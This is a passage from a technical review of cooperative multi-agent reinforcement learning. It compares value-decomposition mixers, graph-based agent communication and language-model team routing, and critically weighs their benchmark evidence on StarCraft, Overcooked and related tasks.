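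The learned edges contributed less than in DICG. Using equal edge weights somewhat reduced performance or speed in two of three battles and slightly helped in the third. The second loss had a larger effect than attention. Much of the advantage over QMIX may therefore come from the mixer's different structure.

One practical advantage of a graph layer is that it accepts any number of nodes, whereas QMIX's mixer has a fixed number of inputs. Naderializadeh and colleagues combined GraphMIX with RODE, a method that assigns roles to agents, and trained six agents against 24 enemies. They then continued training on battles with 8 to 12 agents and 30 enemies, and win rates improved within a million steps.

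### SACHI

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) instead places the graph layers before the agents' utilities. Each agent encodes its current observation and an identity code. An attention step weights every pair of agents, and two graph layers then mix the agents' features with attention much like DGN's. Each agent adds its original encoding to the result and computes its utilities, which go into the same QMIX mixer. The team has one reward, and the loss is also QMIX's. The agents have no recurrent memory, so they act only on the latest observations.

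According to Gupta and colleagues, the agents need no explicit communication protocol when acting, because coordination happens inside the shared model. But that model takes every agent's observation as input, so agents on separate machines would have to exchange features before every action.

They used five small tasks:

- In Reference, each of two agents sees only the other's destination.
- In Speaker-Listener, one agent sees the destination and the other has to walk there.
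- In Crypto, Alice must get a message to Bob over a channel that an opponent can read.
- In Adversary, a team must reach a target without revealing it to an opponent.
- In Disperse, the agents must spread out, one to a zone.

The table gives average final rewards after two million steps, with five runs per method. Higher is better.

| | Reference | Crypto | Speaker-Listener | Adversary | Disperse |
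|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACHI | −25.4 | 48.0 | −17.2 | 85.0 | −0.37 |
| QMIX | −28.8 | −14.3 | −18.5 | 10.5 | −2.57 |
| VDN | −38.4 | 47.7 | −25.7 | 18.7 | −2.59 |
| QTRAN | −39.3 | 46.1 | −34.3 | 79.8 | −4.55 |
| DGN | −42.0 | 48.0 | −17.8 | 83.5 | −0.39 |
| DICG | −35.0 | 13.4 | −22.5 | 36.5 | −0.36 |
| DCG | −27.3 | 50.0 | −21.2 | 40.4 | −1.16 |

SACHI is the only method that is first or close to first on every task. Its lead over QMIX is harder to interpret. Reference, Speaker-Listener and Crypto are hard because one agent has information another needs. QMIX's agents must learn to signal this information through their actions, while SACHI's graph passes it directly. In Crypto, the graph also bypasses the channel that the opponent reads.

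Closing the two largest gaps also does not require a graph. VDN nearly matches SACHI on Crypto, and QTRAN comes within about five points of it on Adversary, although neither method passes messages. On Reference, training for ten million steps instead of two million halved QMIX's deficit from 3.4 to 1.7, and DCG came within 0.4 of SACHI.

Gupta and colleagues give a cleaner estimate by comparing versions of SACHI. On Reference, replacing its graph layers with an ordinary network of the same size lowered the reward from about −26 to −40, while simpler graph layers scored −30 and −35. The graph therefore adds about 14 points for agents of this design. Plain QMIX, whose agents have recurrent memory, scored −28.8 without any graph, so most of that gain only brought SACHI's memoryless agents level with QMIX.

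Gupta and colleagues attribute the gains to attention weights that depend on both the sender and the receiver. They describe DGN as treating all neighbours equally and DICG as weighting messages by the sender alone, but both methods, as published, compute their weights from the features of sender and receiver. This dependence may explain the ablation, but it cannot explain SACHI's lead over the original DGN and DICG.

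### Groups and limited messages

In SACHI, every agent receives messages from every other agent. *HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) limits this exchange to groups. During training, it clusters agents with similar state histories and changes the groups only when enough agents would move. Each group becomes a hyperedge, an edge that can join any number of agents. The output of the hypergraph layer feeds into each agent's utilities, which a monotonic mixer combines as in QMIX. The loss adds two terms to the usual team error, one for compact, well-separated groups and one for selective attention. When acting, agents share observations within their group, so 12 agents in three equal groups send 36 messages per round instead of 132.

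In HYGMA's published formulas, using hyperedges instead of pairwise edges makes little difference. Clustering puts each agent in exactly one group, and the attention weights are normalised over the groups an agent belongs to, so each agent's only weight is always 1. The layer's normalisation then gives each member the average of its group's features, multiplied by a learned matrix. An ordinary graph with equally weighted edges between groupmates would compute the same thing. The layer passes on observations and does not score the group's joint action. Liu and Li report that HYGMA significantly outperformed earlier methods in learning speed and final performance.

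Sending shorter messages is another way to reduce the load. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) propose MARC, which adds attention-based messages of ten numbers each to VDN and QMIX. MARC trains the messages on the team error and a second loss, for which a small network predicts an agent's next observation from past observations and messages. To justify this loss, the paper proves that knowing past messages never increases uncertainty about the next observation. But this holds even for useless messages, so the evidence for the loss has to come from the experiments.

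With the same mixers, adding MARC greatly improved results in a StarCraft battle with two agents against 64 enemies, but made little difference for VDN in an easier battle. MARC also helped in a hunt with four agents, where a joint capture earns a reward of 20 and a lone attempt brings a penalty of up to 4. QMIX and VDN solved the task only at the lowest of three penalties, while MARC solved it at all three. Even with MARC, a monotonic mixer cannot always represent a reward that depends on two agents' actions. But at the highest penalty, an attempt has a positive expected reward if a partner joins in more than one time in six, and messages can help an agent judge when that is likely.

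To simulate limited bandwidth, Pina and colleagues compressed the messages with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The sender transmits only some of the waves, and the receiver rebuilds an approximate message. At 40% compression, the sender transmits six numbers instead of ten. Performance fell as compression rose from 20% to 80%, but the agents still learned, and in one battle VDN with compressed messages clearly outperformed VDN without messages. The test covers predictable compression, which agents can adapt to more easily than random noise or lost messages.

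### Choosing who talks to whom in language-model teams

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses value decomposition, in this case to decide which language models in a team should exchange messages. The team has three language-model agents and a final model that writes the answer. The language models do not change. A small network, shared by the agents, learns which of six communication actions each should take in each round: work alone, send to everyone, query one agent, collect from everyone, pass work on for checking, or debate with a partner. These choices form the graph for that round. A graph network and a recurrent layer produce the agents' utilities, and QMIX's mixer combines them.

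The team's shared reward is

$$R = w_{acc} \cdot \text{accuracy} \;-\; w_{tok} \cdot \min\!\Big(\frac{\text{tokens used}}{10{,}000},\ 1\Big)$$

where tokens are the pieces of text that the models process, and the two weights vary by subject. A correct answer that takes 4,000 tokens earns $w_{acc} - 0.4\,w_{tok}$. Because of the cap, a team that has used 10,000 tokens pays nothing for further messages.

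Jiang and colleagues trained the network for 50 episodes on 15 examples per subject. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the team of agents averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks of coding, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 48.7% for a single model and 68.6% for AutoGen, the best rival framework. When the researchers replaced one agent with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy on 70 questions fell from 92.9% to 90%, a difference of two questions.

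ACTS, by Li, Yu and co-authors, uses a graph both before the utilities and inside the mixer. Attention first selects each agent's partners, and a second attention step in the mixer then sets each agent's weight $\beta_i$ from its incoming and outgoing links in the current graph. The reward has the same form, but the team receives it only in the last round. A good choice of partners in the first round therefore gets credit through the learned value of the next round, as in any Q-learning task with a delayed reward.

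On nine benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B, Li and colleagues report an average of 75.0% for ACTS and 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix, with ACTS using about 15% fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the averages were 69.4% and 63.2%, and ACTS used about 14% fewer tokens. Several of the benchmarks are small, and on those with 30 problems, one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

One ablation of ACTS replaces its graph-based mixer with QMIX's mixer and keeps the rest of the system, to measure what the graph in the mixer adds. Accuracy fell to 71.83% and 63.24% on the two models. The figures reported for Agent Q-Mix are identical, although it also lacks the learned partner selection. Two different systems are unlikely to match to the second decimal on both models, so it is unclear whether this result measures the effect of the mixer alone.

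The network that chooses the links also receives little information about the conversation. Its listed inputs for each agent are an encoding of the task, the agent's identity, whether the agent has answered, its number of links and the tokens used so far. They do not include the content of the answers, so the network cannot react to a disagreement between two agents. Simultaneous choices are also a problem here, as with the two repairs in the pump game. If two agents hold the same fact, one broadcast may be worth its tokens and a second one wasted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their monotonic mixer cannot represent negative effects of this kind, and claim only that it works well enough for these actions.

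The learned behaviour varies with the task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents switched themselves off in 4.2% of choices on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and in 21.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the exam, the team answered 34.4% of 250 questions correctly and a single model answered 33.6%, a difference of two questions. The team used about 50% more tokens than the single model.

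## What comparisons show about the source of the gains

Almost every method described so far outperformed the baselines in the paper that introduced it. How much of each gain came from the decomposition depends on what the test tasks require and how carefully the researchers tuned the baselines.

### What the benchmarks reward

*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) describes the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) as rewarding the team for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. SMACLite, a faster imitation that Marchesini and colleagues used, adds 10 for a kill and 200 for a victory to the damage reward, then scales the total so that a win gives a return of 20. An agent that shoots alone still earns some reward. Concentrating fire is better because a dead enemy stops shooting, but a badly coordinated shot reduces the team's return only a little.

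SMAC's battles also vary little from one to the next. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), Ellis and co-authors showed in 2023 that policies whose only input was the time step could win many of the maps. In response, they built SMACv2, which has more random battles, so a memorised sequence of moves no longer works and one agent's observations can matter for what another should do.

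In predator–prey with penalties, two agents must act in the same step to capture prey. If a joint capture gives a reward of 10 and a lone attempt gives $-P$, an attempt has a positive expected reward only when the partner joins in with a probability above $P/(10+P)$, which is 1/6 for a penalty of 2.

In Overcooked, two cooks put up to three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They are rewarded only for deliveries. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses three kitchens. In the cramped kitchen, the difficulty is avoiding collisions. In the asymmetric one, each cook has a separate space with different advantages. The hardest is a ring, where the cooks must carry ingredients and dishes around the same loop. Even so, Baisero and colleagues suggest that the cooks can often act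 fairly independently. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds scenarios that agents cannot solve just by seeing more of the possible situations during training.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from these and other benchmarks. They trained agents with two policy gradient methods, MAPPO and IPPO. MAPPO's central critic can see the global state during training, while IPPO gives each agent a critic that sees only what the agent sees. For every scenario, they trained one version with recurrent memory and one that reacted only to the latest observation. Memory was necessary for high returns in just 43% of the scenarios.

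They also measured how well one agent's history predicts a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history predicts. In the Multi-Particle Environments, a set of small tasks that includes Reference and Speaker-Listener, every scenario required both memory and coordination. No other suite passed all their tests in every scenario. Memory raised the return by 14.84 in Speaker-Listener, where the listener learns its goal through a narrow message channel, and by 2.50 in a task where agents spread out over landmarks. High scores on many popular benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate agents who know different things.

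### Pair payoffs on StarCraft

VDN is a deep coordination graph (DCG) without edges, so comparing the two shows what pair payoffs add. Pair payoffs were decisive on the penalised hunt, but Böhmer and colleagues found that DCG and VDN performed similarly on almost all of the six StarCraft maps they tested. When both methods were given an extra term that depends on the global state, they differed on only one map, an easy one with 7 Zealots against 32 Banelings.

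They conclude that SMAC probably suffers little from relative overgeneralisation, which fits a reward that pays even for lone attacks.

The StarCraft runs used the most restricted payoffs, with $K = 1$, because full tables of 169 payoffs per edge performed poorly. This restriction could in principle explain the tie, but agents with $K = 1$ payoffs learned the penalised hunt faster than agents with full tables, and $K = 1$ payoffs can represent the hunt exactly. If each agent has a utility of −2 for attempting a capture and the pair has a payoff of 14 when both attempt it, the totals are 10 for a joint capture, −2 for a lone attempt and 0 for no attempt. Since the restricted payoffs can handle punished lone attempts, the StarCraft maps most likely contain few of them.

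DCG with the state term clearly beat QMIX on one very hard map with a mixed army, but QMIX did better on a map with 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots. Böhmer and colleagues note that their QMIX results differ from the published ones. Updating the networks after every episode, along with other small changes, improved QMIX significantly.

### Noise in place of the state

QMIX's mixer takes the global state as input, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues found that QMIX needed it. Marchesini and colleagues tested this by replacing the state with random numbers between 0 and 1 or a vector of zeros. They used three SMACLite maps and four methods, including Qatten, which weights the agents' utilities by attention. They ran each method ten times. Each cell gives the average return with the state, with random numbers and with zeros, out of a maximum of 20.

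| State / random / zeros | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots on each side | 7 Stalkers and 7 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 16.0 / 12.4 / 11.4 | 15.8 / 9.2 / 8.0 | 16.7 / 12.7 / 12.0 |
| Qatten | 12.2 / 11.8 / 11.7 | 16.5 / 12.0 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 11.3 / 11.2 |
| QPLEX | 17.4 / 13.9 / 14.4 | 16.4 / 16.4 / 17.1 | 16.3 / 14.1 / 12.5 |
| DuelMIX | 18.6 / 17.2 / 17.0 | 19.0 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 19.1 / 17.5 / 17.9 |

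The meaningless inputs matched or beat the state in three of the twelve combinations: QPLEX and DuelMIX on the second map, and Qatten on the third. QMIX did much worse without the state on every map. Marchesini and colleagues then tuned the versions without the state on the second map. QMIX recovered to 14.5 with random numbers and 14.7 with zeros, below its 15.8 with the state. QPLEX reached 18.0 and 18.3, compared with 16.2 with the state, although the 16.2 average has a margin of ±2.1.

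One suggested explanation is that noise in the mixer may help by increasing exploration. But feeding the mixer zeros, which contain no noise, worked about as well as feeding it random numbers, so exploration is unlikely to be the main reason. A simpler possible explanation is the structure of the mixers. With a constant input, QMIX's mixer becomes one fixed monotonic function for every situation. QPLEX's weights still depend on the joint action, and DuelMIX computes weights from the agents' own utilities, so both keep some ability to adapt.

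The test supports only the conclusion that some of QPLEX's and DuelMIX's performance on these maps does not depend on knowing the state. The state does matter for QMIX, the baseline in most later papers.

### Tuning QMIX again

Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) noticed that QPLEX and DOP beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in another paper. They examined the code and found that the methods also differed in settings unrelated to the mixer. The mixers also differed in size, with 476,000 parameters in the published version of QPLEX and 41,000 in QMIX.

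They first changed QMIX's settings one at a time:

- Replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam, while eight copies of the game ran in parallel, raised the win rate on the corridor map by 100 points.
- Stretching the decline of $\varepsilon$ from 100,000 steps to 500,000 added 38 points on a map with 6 agents against 8 enemies. At a million steps, training collapsed.
- Widening the networks from 64 units to 256 added 18 points on the map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6.
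- Keeping 5,000 past episodes in the replay buffer made learning more stable than keeping 20,000.

With settings tuned for each map, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on the map with 8 enemies, and from 3% to 93% on the Stalker and Zealot map.

For a fairer comparison, they then used two of the maps to search for one general set of settings for each method, and ran each method five times on nine hard battles. The figures below are averages of their reported median win rates.

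| Win rate | QMIX | VDN | Qatten | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 75% | 43% | 62% | 68% | 56% |
| Average of the other eight battles | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Average of all nine | 94.3% | 90.4% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% |

QMIX ranked first, but nearly all of its lead over VDN comes from a single map, one of the two used for tuning. On the other eight battles, VDN and QMIX are within half a point of each other. On corridor, both won 0% in the original SMAC tests, but after tuning VDN won 98% and QMIX 100%. The settings (and perhaps longer training) therefore mattered far more on corridor than the choice between a sum and a monotonic mixer.

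Hu, Harding and colleagues go further and argue that the monotonic constraint itself helps. They tested it in two policy gradient methods, where a monotonic mixer serves only as a critic and IGM is unnecessary. Removing the constraint made both learn more slowly. They attribute this to a larger search space, since requiring non-negative weights halves the range of each weight.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They say that because SMAC's reward can be divided fairly, with each agent credited for its own damage, the joint value must be divisible too. But additive rewards do not guarantee additive values. If agent 1 kills an enemy that was about to kill agent 2, agent 2's later damage depends on what agent 1 did.

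The comparison also provides little evidence about tasks with penalties. Its one predator–prey task rewards only joint captures, and Hu, Harding and colleagues describe no penalty for a lone attempt. Of the five value-based methods they list, all but Qatten, which they did not run there, scored 39 or 40 out of 40. QMIX again failed on the one-step game with rewards of 12, −12 and 0, but it learned the right joint action when they changed the reward for a lone attempt from −12 to −0.5. Playing A while the teammate acts at random then earns 3.67 on average, against −0.17 for the alternatives. Where a designer controls the reward, softening a penalty may be easier than using a new mixer. But in a task with many steps, it can also change which behaviour is best, for example by making reckless attempts worthwhile.

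### How the older rankings have held up

The Q+FIX mixers outperformed QMIX on SMACv2 in tests by Baisero and colleagues, so the claim that QMIX beats all its successors does not hold there. QMIX and VDN won about the same share of battles there, which also weakens the older ranking of QMIX above VDN. The finding that QTRAN performs poorly on StarCraft has held up.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared eleven methods on eight benchmarks without a programmed enemy, including Overcooked, warehouse robots and tasks with image observations. They conclude that many algorithms that lead on SMAC and a simulated football game may do worse than standard baselines on purely cooperative tasks. They suspect that researchers have fitted their methods to SMAC, which rewards skills such as surviving enemy attacks. Several of the newer methods they tested add exploration bonuses to QMIX or QPLEX, so a good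 StarCraft score for one of these methods is not separate evidence for the underlying mixer.

The decomposition matters more when agents learn only from a fixed dataset. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares choices of mixer, value-learning rule, and method for extracting the final policy from the values. The mixer and the extraction method account for most of the differences in performance, and the value-learning rule for little. The most stable choice was to imitate the actions in the data with more weight on those of higher value, particularly with a non-linear mixer. This agrees with the fixed-dataset tests by Wang, Ren and colleagues, in which VDN did poorly. Agents with fixed data cannot correct a misfit by trying the overrated action, as they could if they collected their own data.

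### Value decomposition and policy gradients

MAPPO trains every agent's policy on the same estimate of how much better than expected the team did, without a mixer or any division of credit, and limits how far each update can move a policy. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer et al., 2020) compared independent learners, central policy gradients and value decomposition across a range of tasks. According to *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu et al., 2022), the 2020 comparison was one of several studies around that time in which well-tuned policy gradients did surprisingly well.

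Fu and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that some tasks have several equally good joint actions. In their XOR game, two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. This is the left-or-right game with one agent's labels swapped, so again no decomposition satisfying IGM can represent the rewards exactly. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, run six times each, all failed to fit them without error.

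Policy gradients with a separate policy for each agent do solve the game. Let agent 1 choose the first action with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. The expected reward is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, and its slope in $p$ is $1 - 2q$. If $q > 1/2$, this slope is negative, so agent 1 moves towards the second action. Once agent 1 favours the second action, agent 2's gradient pushes it further towards the first, until the agents always choose different actions.

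From this, Fu and colleagues conclude that value decomposition fundamentally fails to converge in the game. This conclusion is too strong, because a joint value that slightly prefers one of the two solutions is still faithful. QPLEX can make its error arbitrarily small by valuing the second solution just below the first. Value-based agents that explore can also break the tie, because once agent 2 usually plays the second action, the data favour the first action for agent 1.

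Sharing one network is the bigger obstacle in this game. Two agents with the same policy and the same input each choose the first action with the same probability $p$, so their average reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. Adding an identity code to the input removes this limit, as it did for VDN's agents in narrow corridors. Fu and colleagues report that separate policies also outperformed shared ones in many StarCraft and football scenarios. A policy in which each agent sees the actions of the agents before it can learn every solution at once, but the agents must then send each other their choices.

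Policy-gradient methods are vulnerable to penalties too. In the 8, −12, 0 game, if both agents start by acting at random, the gradient lowers the probability of A for the same reason that VDN's training lowers A's utility. COMA also failed on the penalised hunt in the SHAQ tests.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared both families with five runs per method. In its main testbed, agents on a grid choose which of several tasks to do. If two pick the same one, the nearer agent keeps it and the other loses a turn. Teams had 3 to 9 agents and trained for 2 million or 20 million steps. In 121 of 276 comparisons between two methods on the same configuration, the methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's.

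QMIX agents still clashed less often than independent Q-learning agents when the researchers trained both to avoid clashes by penalising lost turns. With 5 agents and 12 tasks, the conflict rate was 0.124 for QMIX and 0.233 for independent Q-learning. The penalty changed the task return by less than 0.4% for either method. A mixer can thus improve how agents divide the work without improving the return, because a lost turn has little effect on it in this task.

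In a foraging game, independent Q-learning did as well as the more elaborate methods. Two agents that could see everything earned a return of 0.994 with independent Q-learning and 0.984 with MAPPO, and the independent learners had 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up food. These returns are so close to the apparent ceiling that the task can hardly separate the methods by score. The gap was larger in the warehouse task, where four robots made 2.7 deliveries per episode with IPPO and 0.12 with MAPPO after 40 million training steps. The two methods differ mainly in the critic, so the extra information that MAPPO's critic receives during training does not always help. Cardei and colleagues did not run a value decomposition method on the warehouse task.

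Large teams are hard for both families. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies fleets whose vehicles do not affect each other's movement but together must cover a set of destinations. Its method, SALT, trains one policy that can drive a single vehicle to any destination, and uses it to estimate how long each vehicle would need to reach each destination. An optimal transport solver then picks the assignment with the lowest total estimated time. In grid worlds, SALT worked with 128 agents, while MAPPO failed with 8 after two billion interactions. On the street network of southern Manhattan, a policy trained with 20 vehicles handled fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining and cut travel times by 15–21% compared with shortest-path routing.

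In SALT, the task leaves no credit to divide once each vehicle has a destination, because each vehicle's cost then depends only on its own actions. The approach is no longer justified when vehicles block each other or must act together on arrival.

### Matching the mechanism to the task

| Feature of the task | Mechanism the evidence supports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward adds up across agents, as with damage in StarCraft | A sum or a monotonic mixer, carefully tuned | Tuned VDN and QMIX were within half a point on eight of nine battles (Hu, Harding and colleagues) |
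| Penalties for lone attempts, and agents can communicate | Pair payoffs, or several rounds of factorisation | DCG learned the hunt at a penalty of 2 in all eight runs (Böhmer and colleagues); multi-round factorisation still hunted at 5 (Tao and colleagues) |
| Penalties for lone attempts, and agents cannot communicate | Longer or optimistic exploration with a monotonic mixer | QMIX hunted at a penalty of 2 with longer exploration, but not at 5 (Tao and colleagues); optimistic exploration solved a hunt that plain QMIX could not (Zhang and colleagues) |
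| Information held by a teammate | Messages or shared features before the agents choose | DCG came close to the best return when only one agent could see whether a catch would pay (Böhmer and colleagues) |
| Several equally good joint actions | Identity codes or separate policies | Two agents with one shared policy earn at most 0.5 of a possible 1 in the XOR game (Fu and colleagues) |
| Many agents that interact | Messages along a sparse graph that still connects everyone | A numbered graph beat nearest neighbours overall with 20 to 100 agents (Li, Wang and colleagues) |
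| Many agents that do not affect each other's movement | One single-agent policy plus an assignment step | SALT worked with 128 agents, MAPPO failed with 8 (Pezzetti and colleagues) |
| Learning from a fixed dataset | A mixer more flexible than a sum | QPLEX and QTRAN learned well from nine StarCraft datasets, VDN poorly (Wang, Ren and colleagues) |
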